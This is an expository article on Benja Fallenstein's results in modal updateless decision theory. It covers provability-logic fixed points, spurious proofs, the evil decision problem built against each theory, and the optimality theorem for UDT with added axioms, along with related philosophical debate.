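# Benja Fallenstein's results on modal updateless decision theory and evil decision problems

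## Updateless agents written as formulas of provability logic

Modal updateless decision theory is a mathematical model of an agent that decides by looking for proofs about the consequences of its own choice. The agent and its surroundings are both formulas of provability logic, the branch of modal logic about what a formal system can prove. Benja Fallenstein, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gave general definitions for the model in forum posts starting in November 2014 and used them to prove two theorems. The first is that every decision theory of this kind does badly on some problem that a simple rival solves, even though the problem rewards agents only for what they do. The second is that the updateless agent does as well as any agent can on every problem that provably rewards only actions, if the agent searches for proofs in a strong enough system.

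In March 2014, MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the mathematical side of AI safety, announced that Fallenstein had joined after attending four of its workshops (MIRI, 2014). MIRI's *Our Team* page lists Fallenstein's mathematics degree from the University of Vienna and work on self-reference and on uncertainty about mathematical facts. The posts appeared on the Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum, a site for technical research on the problems in MIRI's agenda. A small group used the forum for several months before its public launch on 18 March 2015 (MIRI, *Introducing Intelligent Agent Foundations Forum*, 2015). The AI Alignment Forum superseded it in 2018, according to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry.

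### Newcomb's problem as a program

Updateless decision theory (UDT) goes back to Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). It holds that an agent should choose the output of its decision procedure by what follows from that output, wherever in the world the procedure runs. The theory is called updateless because, before deciding, the agent does not explicitly update its probabilities on what it has observed. In the models below the agent observes nothing, so this feature makes no difference, and only the idea of choosing by the logical consequences of one's own output remains.

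Newcomb's problem is the usual test case. An agent may take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a second box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it foresaw that the agent would take only that one, and has otherwise left it empty. Vladimir Slepnev, a programmer who wrote about UDT on the forum LessWrong, turned the story into code in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011). A universe program U() calls an agent program A(), which returns 1 for the opaque box alone and 2 for both. Slightly compressed, it looks like this:

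```
def U():
    opaque = 1000000 if A() == 1 else 0    # the prediction
    extra  = 0 if A() == 1 else 1000       # the choice
    return opaque + extra
```

The prediction and the choice both call A(), so it cannot return 1 in one place and 2 in the other. An agent earns $1,000,000 if it returns 1 and $1,000 if it returns 2.

The universe U() may call the agent A(), but A() cannot run U() to see what it would earn, because U() would run A(), which would run U() again, and the calls would never end. A() does have the source code of both programs, including its own, through quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own text. It can therefore reason about U() without running it, by searching for proofs of sentences such as "if A() returns 1, then U() returns 1,000,000" and "if A() returns 2, then U() returns 1,000". Both sentences follow from the text of U() alone, whatever the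 code of A() is. An agent that finds these two proofs, and no others that conflict with them, takes one box.

An ordinary proof search has no natural end, because an agent that has not yet found a proof cannot tell whether searching longer would find one. Slepnev gave the agent a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program will ever stop. The agent can find out whether a sentence is provable by using the oracle on a program that searches for a proof of the sentence and stops when it finds one.

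### Provability as a logical operator

The proofs are in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can code statements about programs and proofs as statements about numbers, so PA can express statements about its own theorems. Provability logic, or GL (after Gödel and Löb), represents these using propositional logic with one extra symbol, the box, where □φ means that PA proves φ. The symbol ⊤ stands for the true sentence and ⊥ for the false one, so □⊥ means that PA proves a contradiction, and ¬□⊥ means that PA is consistent. PA is consistent, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it does not prove its own consistency.

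The axiom □(□φ → φ) → □φ sets GL apart from other modal logics. It expresses Löb's theorem: if PA proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then PA proves φ. So PA proves □φ → φ only when it already proves φ, even though everything PA proves is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* traces the theorem to a question that the logician Leon Henkin asked in 1952 about sentences equivalent to their own provability. Löb's theorem implies that if PA proves φ ↔ □φ, then PA proves φ. Henkin's sentence will shortly reappear in the reasoning of an agent that makes a bad choice.

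Using GL instead of PA loses nothing that matters here, because GL proves a modal formula exactly when PA proves every arithmetical sentence obtained by filling in the variables. A computer can also decide whether GL proves a given formula. Barasz, Christiano, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) had already used GL in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* to build agents that read each other's source code and cooperate.

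### Fixed points and how to compute them

Slepnev, who posts as cousin_it, carried UDT over into the same logic in November 2014, in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality* (the copy on the AI Alignment Forum bears a 2017 date). Its smallest agent has one action, which it either performs or does not, and one outcome that it wants. Let A be the sentence that it acts and O the sentence that the outcome occurs. The agent acts if it can prove that acting implies the outcome:

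A ↔ □(A → O)

Since O usually depends on A, this defines A in terms of itself. Such a definition can have no solution, as with p ↔ ¬p, or too many, as with p ↔ p, which every sentence satisfies. The fixed point theorem, which Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin proved independently in 1975, gives a condition that rules out both problems. A formula F(p) is modalized in p if p occurs in it only inside boxes. For any such F(p), there is a formula B without p such that GL proves B ↔ F(B), and GL proves that any two such B are equivalent. The theorem also covers several interlocking definitions at once, which will matter when there is more than one action.

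If O is A, acting brings about the outcome. The condition becomes A ↔ □(A → A). PA proves A → A, so A = ⊤ and the agent acts. If O is ¬A, the outcome occurs if the agent refrains. The condition becomes A ↔ □(A → ¬A), which simplifies to A ↔ □¬A and has the solution A = □⊥. Because PA is consistent, □⊥ is false, so the agent refrains and again gets the outcome. The solution is also □⊥ when O is ⊥, but in that case neither choice can bring about the outcome.

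The answer □⊥ is not obvious, and there is a mechanical way to find it. One evaluates formulas at levels 0, 1, 2 and so on. At any level, □φ is true if φ is true at every lower level, while "not", "and" and "implies" work as usual within the level. There is nothing below level 0, so every formula that starts with a box is true there. The value of a formula without variables stops changing from some level on, and that final value is its real truth value. PA proves the formula exactly when it is true at all levels. For A ↔ □¬A the computation runs as follows:

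| Level | □¬A | A | ¬A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false |
| 1 | false | false | true |
| 2 | false | false | true |

At level 0 the box is true because there are no lower levels, so A must be true too. At every later level the box is false, because it requires ¬A to hold at all lower levels and ¬A fails at level 0, so A is false. The formula □⊥ is also true at level 0 and false afterwards, so GL proves that it is equivalent to A. The table also shows that PA does not prove that the agent refrains, since ¬A fails at level 0.

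Sevilla Molina (2016) works through Gödel's and Henkin's sentences in this way in *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*. The levels are a simple case of the possible-worlds models for GL, forming a chain in which each world has access to those below it. The method also shows why the theorem requires a modalized formula. When p occurs only inside boxes, its value at each level depends only on values at lower levels, so the computation is not circular.

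### Spurious proofs and the chicken rule

Spurious proofs are a difficulty for an agent that chooses by provable implications. An implication is true whenever its first half is false. When the agent must choose between $5 and $10 and takes the $5, the sentence "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is therefore true. If PA can prove that the agent takes the $5, PA can also prove this sentence. Such a proof is called spurious because it succeeds only when the agent provably does not take the action in question.

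In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (2012), Slepnev constructed a case where an agent acts on a spurious proof, and credited Fallenstein with first pointing out the problem. The agent receives a proof from a separate search program, checks it, and takes the action that the proof shows to be best. The program searches for a proof of the sentence X, which says that taking the $5 yields $5 and not taking it yields at most $5. Suppose that X is provable. Then the search finds a proof and the agent takes the $5. This makes the first half of X true, and the second half is vacuously true. The argument can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem, PA then proves X, so the search succeeds and the agent takes the $5 on the basis of a valid proof.

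The example is shorter in box notation, with a standing for "the agent takes the $5". The agent takes the $10 if there is no proof of X. Not taking the $5 really yields $10, so X is true exactly when a is. The agent's rule is therefore a ↔ □a, which is Henkin's sentence. It is true at level 0, therefore at level 1, and so on for every level, so its fixed point is ⊤.

The search program could arise without anyone planting it on purpose. Slepnev considered a universe where the branch that pays $10 contains a long computation. The computation lengthens the genuine proof that $10 is better, but not the spurious proof, which can ignore that branch. A search that started with the actions likely to have shorter proofs could find the spurious proof by accident.

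The halting-oracle model of 2011 already contained a defence against spurious proofs, which Slepnev developed with Vladimir Nesov. The agent first checks whether PA proves that it will not take some action, and if so, it takes that action immediately. This is the chicken rule, named after the game in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem PA proved that returning 1 leads to a payoff of 42. PA also proves, from the text of U(), that returning 1 leads to 1,000,000, so it would prove that A() does not return 1. The chicken rule would then make A() return 1, and PA would have proved something false. Since PA proves no falsehoods, the spurious proof cannot exist. This reasoning takes place outside PA, which cannot prove its own soundness, and the agent itself never learns that it is safe.

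### Decision theories and decision problems

Slepnev's post described a particular agent. In a comment on the post, Fallenstein pointed out that the same logic could also define what decision theories and decision problems are, and sketched both definitions. Fallenstein then wrote a tutorial on translating programs with a halting oracle into modal formulas, a primer on provability logic published on 15 November 2014, and a post with the settled definitions.

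An agent has m possible actions, and its world has n possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. Outcomes the agent values equally share a rank. A modal decision problem is a list of formulas P₁, …, Pₙ in the variables a₁, …, aₘ, where aᵢ means "the agent takes action i" and Pⱼ is the condition under which outcome j results. GL must prove that exactly one formula in the list is true. In Newcomb's problem, if a₁ means taking only the opaque box, then P₁ = a₁ is the condition for getting the million and P₂ = ¬a₁ is the condition for getting the thousand.

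A modal decision theory is a list of formulas T₁, …, Tₘ in the variables u₁, …, uₙ, where uⱼ stands for "outcome j occurs" and Tᵢ states when the agent takes action i. Again, GL must prove that exactly one of the formulas is true. Every Tᵢ must also be modalized in all its variables, which is not required of the formulas in a decision problem. The universe program can run the agent and respond to what it does, so aᵢ may appear outside a modal box. It may also appear inside one, for instance if a predictor fills the opaque box only when PA proves that the agent will take one box. The agent cannot run the universe and has access to it only through proofs, so uⱼ must appear only inside modal boxes.

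The fixed point theorem guarantees a definite result for every pairing of a theory with a problem. Substituting the problem's formulas for the outcome variables turns Tᵢ(u₁, …, uₙ) into Tᵢ(P₁(a₁, …, aₘ), …, Pₙ(a₁, …, aₘ)). Each uⱼ occurs inside a box in the theory, so every action variable that replaces it is also inside a box, even if it was outside any box in the problem. The combined formulas are therefore modalized in a₁, …, aₘ, and by the theorem there are sentences A₁, …, Aₘ, without variables, such that GL proves each Aᵢ equivalent to Tᵢ(P₁(A₁, …, Aₘ), …, Pₙ(A₁, …, Aₘ)). These sentences describe the agent's action, and substituting them into the problem's formulas gives sentences U₁, …, Uₙ that describe the outcome. Any other solution is provably equivalent to this one, and GL allows the substitution of provably equivalent formulas even inside boxes, so both the action and the outcome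 are unique.

This would fail without the requirement on theories. For example, a theory could have the agent take both boxes exactly when the million is there, with no □ around "the million is there". Combined with Newcomb's problem, this theory requires A₁ ↔ ¬A₁, which nothing satisfies. The contradiction is the logical counterpart of two programs calling each other forever.

### The modal UDT algorithm

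Modal UDT is one modal decision theory among many. Fallenstein stated it as a search through pairs of outcomes and actions:

1. Start with the best outcome and go through the actions in a fixed order.
2. If PA proves "if I take this action, this outcome results", take the action and stop.
3. If no action passes, move to the next best outcome and go through the actions again.
4. If no pair passes at all, take a fixed default action, by convention the first.

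Slepnev instead described the agent as collecting all provable implications and then picking an action with the highest-ranked outcome, but both versions choose the same action. Turning the procedure into formulas is tedious but straightforward. The agent asks m × n yes-or-no questions of the form □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ). Two actions and two outcomes give four questions and sixteen possible patterns of answers. Each pattern determines which action the procedure takes, and Tᵢ is the disjunction of the patterns that lead to action i. The formulas mention the agent's own action only inside boxes, so the fixed point theorem can remove that reference, leaving a theory in the outcome variables alone.

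In the choice between $5 and $10, the order of the actions affects what PA can prove about the agent. Suppose A₁ means taking the $5 and A₂ means taking the $10. The best outcome, receiving $10, is equivalent to A₂. The agent first checks whether A₁ provably implies A₂. Since the two actions exclude each other, this amounts to checking whether A₁ is provably false. If it is not, the agent checks whether A₂ provably implies A₂, which it does. Therefore A₁ ↔ □¬A₁, the condition in the table above, and A₁ = □⊥. The agent takes the $10, though PA cannot prove that it will. If A₁ instead means taking the $10, the first check succeeds, so the agent takes the $10 and PA proves that it does.

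In the second ordering, PA therefore also proves that the agent does not take the $5, and hence proves the spurious implication "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $10". Slepnev had remarked that the approach makes spurious implications unprovable, and Fallenstein used an example of this kind to correct the claim. The agent either obtains the best outcome on its list or finds no spurious proofs. If PA proves that the agent will not take action i, then it also proves that i implies every outcome, including the best one. The search must therefore stop while it is still on the best outcome, at i or an earlier action, and the agent takes the action at which it stops. PA has proved that this action implies the best outcome, and PA's theorems are true, so the best outcome occurs.

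Modal UDT has no explicit chicken step because its search order serves the same purpose. The 2011 agent looked for a single payoff for each action, so a spurious proof of a low payoff could have led it to reject a good action. Modal UDT checks the best outcome first. Abram Demski, another commenter on Slepnev's post, observed that an action the agent provably will not take can be shown to lead to arbitrarily good results, which gives the agent a reason to take it.

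The search can also miss an action that leads to the best outcome because PA is too weak to prove that it does. This can happen even on a fair problem, where rewards depend only on the agent's actions. Modal UDT then takes an action that PA can prove leads to a worse outcome, or takes its default action.

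## Fair problems and the evil problem built against each decision theory

Every modal decision theory fails some fair problem, so modal UDT's failures do not come from a flaw in its search procedure. The informal argument for this predates Fallenstein's posts. The LessWrong user drnickbone had devised problems that defeat timeless decision theory (TDT), a relative of UDT proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky. A TDT agent reasons as if its choice also determines what every copy of its decision procedure does.

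In the first problem, a truthful predictor called Omega sets out the two boxes of Newcomb's problem. Omega has filled the opaque box according to what a simulated TDT agent chose, no matter who is now choosing. A TDT agent knows that its choice matches the simulation's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action only by what the action causes. A CDT agent works out that the simulated agent took one box, takes both, and gets $1,001,000.

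The second problem has ten boxes, and the agent may take only one. Omega puts $1,000,000 in the box that a simulated TDT agent is least likely to take, choosing the lowest-numbered box if there is a tie. A TDT agent can do no better than pick at random, which gives it a 10% chance of getting the money. Any other agent can work this out and take box 1.

Drnickbone contrasted these problems with an openly unfair one, in which Omega leaves the opaque box empty whenever it detects a TDT agent. In the ten-box problem, Omega never examines the agent in the room, so two agents who take the same box win the same amount, whatever their reasoning.

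Commenters on the post extended the ten-box problem to any decision theory, since Omega could simulate another theory and hide the money from it in the same way. One simplified it to two boxes, with $100 in the one the simulated agent does not choose. Others doubted that the problems made sense. If Omega is truthful, the simulated agent hears the same announcement as the real one, so its problem seems to contain a further simulation, and so on without end. One reader compared this with Gödel's self-referential sentences, which nobody could use until Gödel showed how to construct them.

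Fallenstein supplied the missing construction in a post in November 2014. The post is now dated 10 January 2015, but its sequel of 15 November 2014 refers to it as the previous day's, so the later date probably comes from a re-posting or an edit.

### Fairness as a formula

Let a and b be lists of formulas describing the actions of two agents, and let a ↔ b mean that the lists agree entry by entry. A decision problem P is provably extensional if GL proves:

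(a ↔ b) → (P(a) ↔ P(b))

Fairness requires that two agents that act alike get the same outcome. This condition holds whenever the action variables appear only outside boxes. The truth of P(a) then depends only on which entries of a are true, so the condition is a tautology of propositional logic, and GL proves all such tautologies. Newcomb's problem in its simple form, with P₁ = a₁ and P₂ = ¬a₁, meets the condition for this reason.

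The substitution rule in Fallenstein's *A primer on provability logic* applies only to formulas that GL has proved equivalent. The fairness condition covers any two agents that act alike, even if PA cannot prove that they do. The rule therefore does not show that every problem meets the condition.

Fallenstein's counterexample is easiest to follow with a predictor who fills the opaque box only if PA proves that the agent will take one box. One agent takes one box unconditionally, so its action is ⊤. Another takes one box if PA is consistent, so its action is ¬□⊥. PA is consistent, and both agents take one box. PA proves this of the first agent but not of the second, because it cannot prove its own consistency. The first agent finds a million and the second finds an empty box. For these two agents, the fairness condition requires

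(⊤ ↔ ¬□⊥) → (□⊤ ↔ □¬□⊥),

which simplifies to ¬□⊥ → □¬□⊥, or "if PA is consistent, PA proves that it is consistent". That is false, and GL proves only true things.

In a provably extensional problem, each action leads to the same outcome whichever agent takes it. It can still be hard to prove which action leads to which outcome, and evil problems rely on this difficulty.

### Building the evil problem

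Let T be any modal decision theory with at least two actions and two outcomes. The evil problem compares the action of whichever agent faces it with the action that T would take in the same situation. Fallenstein's construction has three steps:

1. Let F₁(a, b) be ¬(a ↔ b), let F₂(a, b) be a ↔ b, and let every later Fⱼ be ⊥. The best outcome results if the two actions differ, and the second-best if they match.
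2. Find sentences B₁, …, Bₘ, without variables, such that GL proves Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(F(B, B)) for every i. They exist by the fixed point theorem, because T's formulas are modalized.
3. Put B in the place of b, so that P(a) = F(a, B).

Some copies of the post print the negated formula for both F₁ and F₂. The formula for F₂ must not be negated, because otherwise both conditions would hold whenever the actions differ.

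P is a decision problem because F₁ and F₂ are negations of each other, so exactly one condition is true. It is also fair because the variables in a appear only outside boxes. The sentences in B may contain many boxes, but they contain no variables.

We still have to show that B is what T does when it faces P. T's action on P is the unique solution of the equation Bᵢ ↔ Tᵢ(P(B)), which replaces the endless chain of simulations. We already solved this equation in step 2, because P(B) is the same as F(B, B).

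T's action matches B, so T gets the second-best outcome. A theory that always takes some other fixed action gets the best one. Such a constant theory trivially satisfies the definition of a modal decision theory, with ⊤ as the formula for its chosen action and ⊥ for the rest.

The equation for B also explains why no other design of T would help. B always agrees with itself, so GL proves that F(B, B) is equivalent to the list ⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥. T's action on the evil problem is therefore given by Tᵢ(⊥, ⊤, ⊥, …, ⊥). The same formulas give its action in a world where every agent gets the second-best outcome whatever it does. A modal decision theory works from formulas for the outcomes with its own action already filled in, and these formulas are provably equivalent in the two cases. T must therefore act identically in both, although an agent that acts differently would do better in one of them.

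### Modal UDT on its own evil problem

The smallest case, modal UDT over PA with two actions and two outcomes, is simple enough to compute by hand. Let B₁ be the sentence that UDT takes action 1, so that B₂ is equivalent to ¬B₁. For UDT itself, the best outcome is equivalent to ⊥ and the second-best to ⊤. Its search then goes as follows:

1. If PA proves that action 1 implies the best outcome, take action 1. Since that outcome is equivalent to ⊥, this check passes exactly when □¬B₁ is true.
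2. Otherwise, if PA proves that action 2 implies the best outcome, take action 2. This check passes exactly when □¬B₂ is true, which is the same as □B₁.
3. Otherwise, take action 1, because PA certainly proves that action 1 implies the second-best outcome.

UDT takes action 1 if the first check passes or the second fails, which gives B₁ ↔ (□¬B₁ ∨ ¬□B₁). Evaluating this by levels gives:

| Level | □¬B₁ | □B₁ | B₁ | Action |
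|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | true | 1 |
| 1 | false | true | false | 2 |
| 2 | false | false | true | 1 |
| 3 and above | false | false | true | 1 |

Both boxes are true at level 0, as always. At level 1, □B₁ is still true because B₁ held at level 0, so the second check passes and the action switches to 2. From level 2 on, neither B₁ nor ¬B₁ has held at every lower level, so the search reaches the third check. The sentence □⊥ is true only at level 0, and □□⊥ is true only at levels 0 and 1. The solution is therefore

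B₁ ↔ (□⊥ ∨ ¬□□⊥).

The truth value that persists at higher levels is the actual one, so UDT takes action 1 and gets the second-best outcome. The theory "always take action 2" gets the best outcome. PA cannot prove B₁, because B₁ fails at level 1.

UDT makes no mistake in its reasoning here, since PA correctly proves that UDT will get the second-best outcome whichever action it takes. The constant theory wins because of B₁, a true sentence that PA cannot prove. PA+2, which adds the axiom ¬□□⊥, proves B₁ immediately, so modal UDT takes action 2 and wins if it searches for proofs in PA+2. A different evil problem can be built against this stronger agent.

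### Does the winner only think longer?

Paul Christiano, one of Fallenstein's co-authors on the program-cooperation paper, suggested in the comments that an optimal decision theory might still be possible. An agent that chooses at random escapes the evil problem if its environment cannot observe the random draw. Christiano also proposed a weaker standard, under which UDT should do at least as well as any competitor on a fair problem once it knows what the competitor does.

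Fallenstein replied that drnickbone's ten-box problem already covers randomized agents. If there are N boxes and the money is in the one the targeted theory is least likely to choose, an agent using that theory picks the winning box with probability at most 1/N.

Christiano called this a computational trick. The CDT agent has to work out what the UDT agent does before it can find the money, so it must think strictly longer. It is no surprise if an agent with eleven years to think beats one with ten. If the UDT agent is told what the CDT agent decides, it can do equally well. On this view, the CDT agent wins because it has information that the UDT agent lacks, not because it is wiser.

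Christiano added a variant of Newcomb's problem to the exchange that challenges the weaker standard. The probability that the opaque box is full equals the probability that a UDT agent would take one box after learning that the CDT agent takes both. A UDT agent with this information still faces a prediction of its own choice, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000, while the CDT agent takes both and gets $1,001,000. Knowing the rival's action is therefore not enough for UDT to do as well as the rival, and Fallenstein's later comparison of UDT with arbitrary rivals assumes that UDT can also prove what outcome the rival obtains.

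In the modal setting, the strength of the proof system takes the place of thinking time, because agents with a halting oracle never run out of time. Christiano's description fits some of the theories that beat UDT on its evil problem. One of them takes action 2 if B₁ is true and action 1 otherwise. GL proves that this theory gets the best outcome, since UDT's decision is written into its formulas. The description does not fit "always take action 2", which involves no thinking. That theory succeeds only because the problem happens to reward action 2, and it would lose on an equally simple problem that rewards action 1.

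The objection is persuasive about what the loss means, because losing on an evil problem is poor evidence of bad reasoning. But the theorem still holds, because giving a theory more information produces a different theory with its own evil problem.

### Judging theories by their winnings

The result creates a difficulty for anyone who ranks decision theories by how much their followers win, a common way of arguing for one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Skalse (2021) presented this difficulty to philosophers, without using provability logic, in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*. Skalse cites neither drnickbone nor Fallenstein and seems to have reached the argument independently.

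Skalse's agent must choose between a transparent box with $1,000 and an opaque one. The opaque box contains $2,000 if a given theory, XDT, forbids taking it, and nothing if XDT permits it. If XDT requires the transparent box, its followers get $1,000, while anyone who takes the opaque box gets $2,000. If XDT requires the opaque box, its followers get nothing, while others can take $1,000. Either way, followers of a theory that recommends the opposite choice get $1,000 more.

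XDT might also permit taking either box, perhaps with certain probabilities of choosing each. The opaque box is then empty, and a theory that always takes the transparent one does at least as well as XDT and sometimes better. The one exception is a theory that permits an agent to take the opaque box with certainty but does not require it. An agent following such a theory could win, but the theory would not guarantee it. Adding a rule that settles this case creates a refined theory, which has its own problem case. If XDT's advice depends on the agent's prior beliefs, the setup can take those into account too.

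This problem is harder to dismiss than Newcomb's. Whoever sets it up only has to compute what XDT recommends, which must be possible if anyone is to follow XDT, and doesn't have to predict what the agent facing the boxes will do. Every agent also faces the same boxes with the same contents, so the problem avoids an objection that defenders of CDT sometimes make to Newcomb's problem, that one-boxers get rich because the predictor has given them better options.

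Skalse considers the reply that followers of different theories do not face the same problem. An XDT agent that knows which theory it follows has different beliefs about the opaque box than a rival does, even though the boxes and everything the two agents observe are identical. Requiring equal beliefs would block the counterexample, but it would also deprive UDT advocates of a favourite argument. It would rule out comparing one-boxers with two-boxers in Newcomb's problem whenever they can predict their own choices, since each could then infer what the opaque box contains.

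Another reply is that XDT can be right to recommend the transparent box, because its followers get $1,000 and would have got nothing if it had recommended the other box. This reply compares what XDT's followers get with what they would have got if XDT had given different advice, rather than with what another agent gets. *Third-person counterfactuals* draws the same distinction for UDT. Skalse objects that a rival who takes the $2,000 does not seem to be making a mistake either. The rational choice would then depend on which theory the agent already follows, and Skalse suspects this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems after all.

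The reply also distinguishes Skalse's problem from Fallenstein's. In Skalse's problem, one recommendation leaves XDT's followers with $1,000 and the other leaves them with nothing, which is a reason for XDT to recommend the first. In Fallenstein's problem, the theory under attack gets the second-best outcome whatever it chooses.

The dispute over winnings has continued around functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed and which also recommends one-boxing. Wolfgang Schwarz recounts their case as follows: a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent, and one-boxers fare better even when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz counters with a case in which irrational agents end up richer. Restricting the contest to fair problems rules out the crudest such cases, such as a prize for belonging to the wrong school of decision theory. It does not rule out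 evil problems, which meet the fairness test but have a different winner for each theory under attack.

Some philosophers say that UDT and other theories can disagree without either being wrong because they answer different questions. UDT addresses which policy is best, while the others address which single action is best. *coherent care* attributes a view of this kind to Daniel Herrmann and finds a similar one in Will MacAskill's criticism of functional decision theory. In Skalse's problem, the best policy for XDT to recommend is taking the transparent box, but given that recommendation, the best single action is taking the opaque one. *coherent care* rejects this view, arguing that an agent is essentially a collection of related decisions with a continuing purpose, so the standards for its policy and its individual actions cannot simply diverge.

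## The optimality theorem and the condition it needs

On 15 November 2014, a day after presenting the evil problems, Fallenstein proved that modal UDT can do as well as any agent on any fair problem if it has suitable extra axioms. For every provably extensional decision problem, there is a true formula φ, without variables, such that modal UDT, searching for proofs in PA+φ (PA with φ as an additional axiom), gets the best outcome any agent can get. As *Third-person counterfactuals* points out, the comparison is with other agents in the same problem, not with other actions by the same agent.

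The optimality theorem is compatible with evil problems because the axioms with which UDT succeeds are chosen after the problem is fixed. An evil problem is built in the opposite order, to make an already fixed theory, including its proof system, fail. No single φ works for every fair problem, since UDT with that φ is itself a modal decision theory and has its own evil problem.

The theorem adapts an earlier result to provability logic. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran visited MIRI for two days in 2014, and he, Soares and Fallenstein proved the earlier version, which covers UDT agents that consider only proofs up to a certain length. Fallenstein planned to post this more complicated version separately, but it seems never to have been published. In the nearest later work, *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) adapts Löb's theorem to agents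 with limited resources and applies it to cooperation between programs, not to the optimality of UDT.

### Adding an axiom

The box in GL refers to proofs in PA, but it can also express proofs in a stronger system PA+φ, which adds φ to PA as an axiom. By the deduction theorem of first-order logic, PA+φ proves ψ exactly when PA proves φ → ψ, so □(φ → ψ) means that PA+φ proves ψ. If there are several new axioms, φ can be their conjunction.

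Modal UDT over PA+φ runs the same search as before, with □(φ → (Aᵢ → Uⱼ)) in place of □(Aᵢ → Uⱼ). The outcome variables still occur only inside boxes, so this is still a modal decision theory.

### The proof

Let f(i) be the outcome of action i in the given fair problem. Let χ(i) be the list with ⊤ in place i and ⊥ everywhere else, which describes an agent that takes action i. If f(i) = j, then Pⱼ(χ(i)) is a true sentence stating that action i leads to outcome j. Let φ be the conjunction of these sentences, one for each action, so that φ correctly gives the outcome of every action.

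Let j\* be the best outcome in the table and i\* the lowest-numbered action that leads to it. No agent can do better than j\*, because every agent takes one of the actions and gets the outcome listed for it. The proof shows that (j\*, i\*) is the first pair to pass in UDT's search.

The pair passes because PA+φ proves that taking i\* implies getting j\*. The proof in PA+φ assumes that the agent takes i\*. Since the agent takes exactly one action, its list of actions agrees with χ(i\*) entry by entry. By the fairness condition, which GL proves, the agent gets the same outcome as χ(i\*), and by φ that outcome is j\*.

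Now suppose that some earlier pair passed. UDT would take the action in the first such pair, i′, having proved that it leads to outcome j′. Since φ is true, PA+φ proves only true sentences, so the agent would get j′. But j′ can't be better than j\*, because j\* is the best possible outcome. Nor can j′ be j\*, because i′ would then be a lower-numbered action than i\* leading to j\*, and there is no such action.

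Soundness protects UDT from spurious proofs here as it does over PA, as long as φ is true. If φ wrongly listed a bad action as leading to the best outcome, UDT could take that action.

In many problems, PA alone is strong enough. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, give the example of an agent playing the Prisoner's Dilemma against an identical copy. The agent gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate, 1 if both defect and 0 if it cooperates while the other defects. The copy always does what the agent does, so PA can prove that cooperating yields 2 and defecting yields 1. UDT finds no proof that either action yields 3, then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

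### Doing as well as a known rival

Christiano suggested a stronger version of the theorem in a comment, and Fallenstein proved it in *Improving the modal UDT optimality result*. Let T be any modal decision theory and P any fair problem. Suppose that φ is true and that PA+φ proves which action T takes on P and which outcome T gets. Then UDT over PA+φ gets an outcome at least as good as T's.

To prove the theorem, suppose PA+φ proves that T takes action i and gets outcome j. By fairness, PA+φ also proves that UDT would get j by taking i. UDT's search must therefore stop at this pair or an earlier one, and every earlier pair has an outcome at least as good as j. Because PA+φ is sound, UDT actually gets the outcome in the pair where its search stops.

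The original theorem follows when T is the theory that always takes the best action. UDT then needs only the table's row for that action.

PA does not meet this condition in the evil problem for UDT over PA. It can easily prove that the winning theory, "always take action 2", takes action 2, but it cannot prove which outcome this leads to.

### Consistency axioms are enough

A comment on the post described a further simplification by Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff, which uses PA+n with a large enough n instead of an axiom tailored to each problem. This works because for every formula without variables, there is some n such that PA+n proves either the formula or its negation.

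Evaluating formulas by level shows why. The formula □ⁿ⊥ is true at the levels below n and false from level n on. Its negation is an axiom of PA+n, so PA+n proves exactly the formulas that are true at every level from n upward. The truth value of a formula without variables stops changing at some level. If n is at least that level, PA+n proves the formula if its final value is true and refutes it if its final value is false.

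The maximum depth of nested boxes in a formula is always a large enough n, because a formula with no boxes has the same value at every level, and putting a box around a formula delays its final value by at most one level.

The table of actions and outcomes is a true formula without variables, so PA+n proves it for every sufficiently large n. Unlike the table, the axiom ¬□ⁿ⊥ contains no information about the particular problem. For any finite list of fair problems, there is an n that works for every problem on the list, but no single n works for all fair problems.

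The comment called the fact about settling formulas an unpublished folk theorem, but a later note credited it to the logician George Boolos. According to the same note, Fallenstein checked that the optimality result should also hold for a modal UDT that uses the chicken rule.

### The evil problem in a stronger system

The theorem explains why UDT over PA+2 wins the evil problem for UDT over PA. The table of actions and outcomes for that problem is equivalent to B₁, the sentence that UDT over PA takes action 1, and PA+2 proves B₁.

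PA+1 does not prove B₁, because B₁ is false at level 1. UDT over PA+1 wins anyway. A proof in PA+1 has to hold only from level 1 upward, so at any given level the agent's checks depend on the lower levels from 1 on:

| Level | UDT over PA takes | "Action 1 implies the best outcome" | "Action 2 implies the best outcome" | UDT over PA+1 takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | action 1 | passes | passes | action 1 |
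| 1 | action 2 | passes | passes | action 1 |
| 2 | action 1 | passes | passes | action 1 |
| 3 and above | action 1 | fails | passes | action 2 |

At levels 0 and 1 the agent has nothing to check, so it takes the first action it considers, action 1. At level 2 it checks only level 1. The two agents act differently there, so action 1 gets the best outcome and passes again. At level 3 the check on action 1 fails, because both agents took action 1 at level 2. The check on action 2 passes, because the agent has not yet taken action 2. It keeps passing at higher levels, where taking action 2 gets the best outcome.

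PA+1 can therefore prove "if I take action 2, I get the best outcome" without proving what UDT over PA does. The table of outcomes is wrong only at level 1, where the new agent takes action 1, so the implication is still true there because its antecedent is false. UDT wins whenever its proof system proves the table, but it can sometimes win even when the system doesn't.

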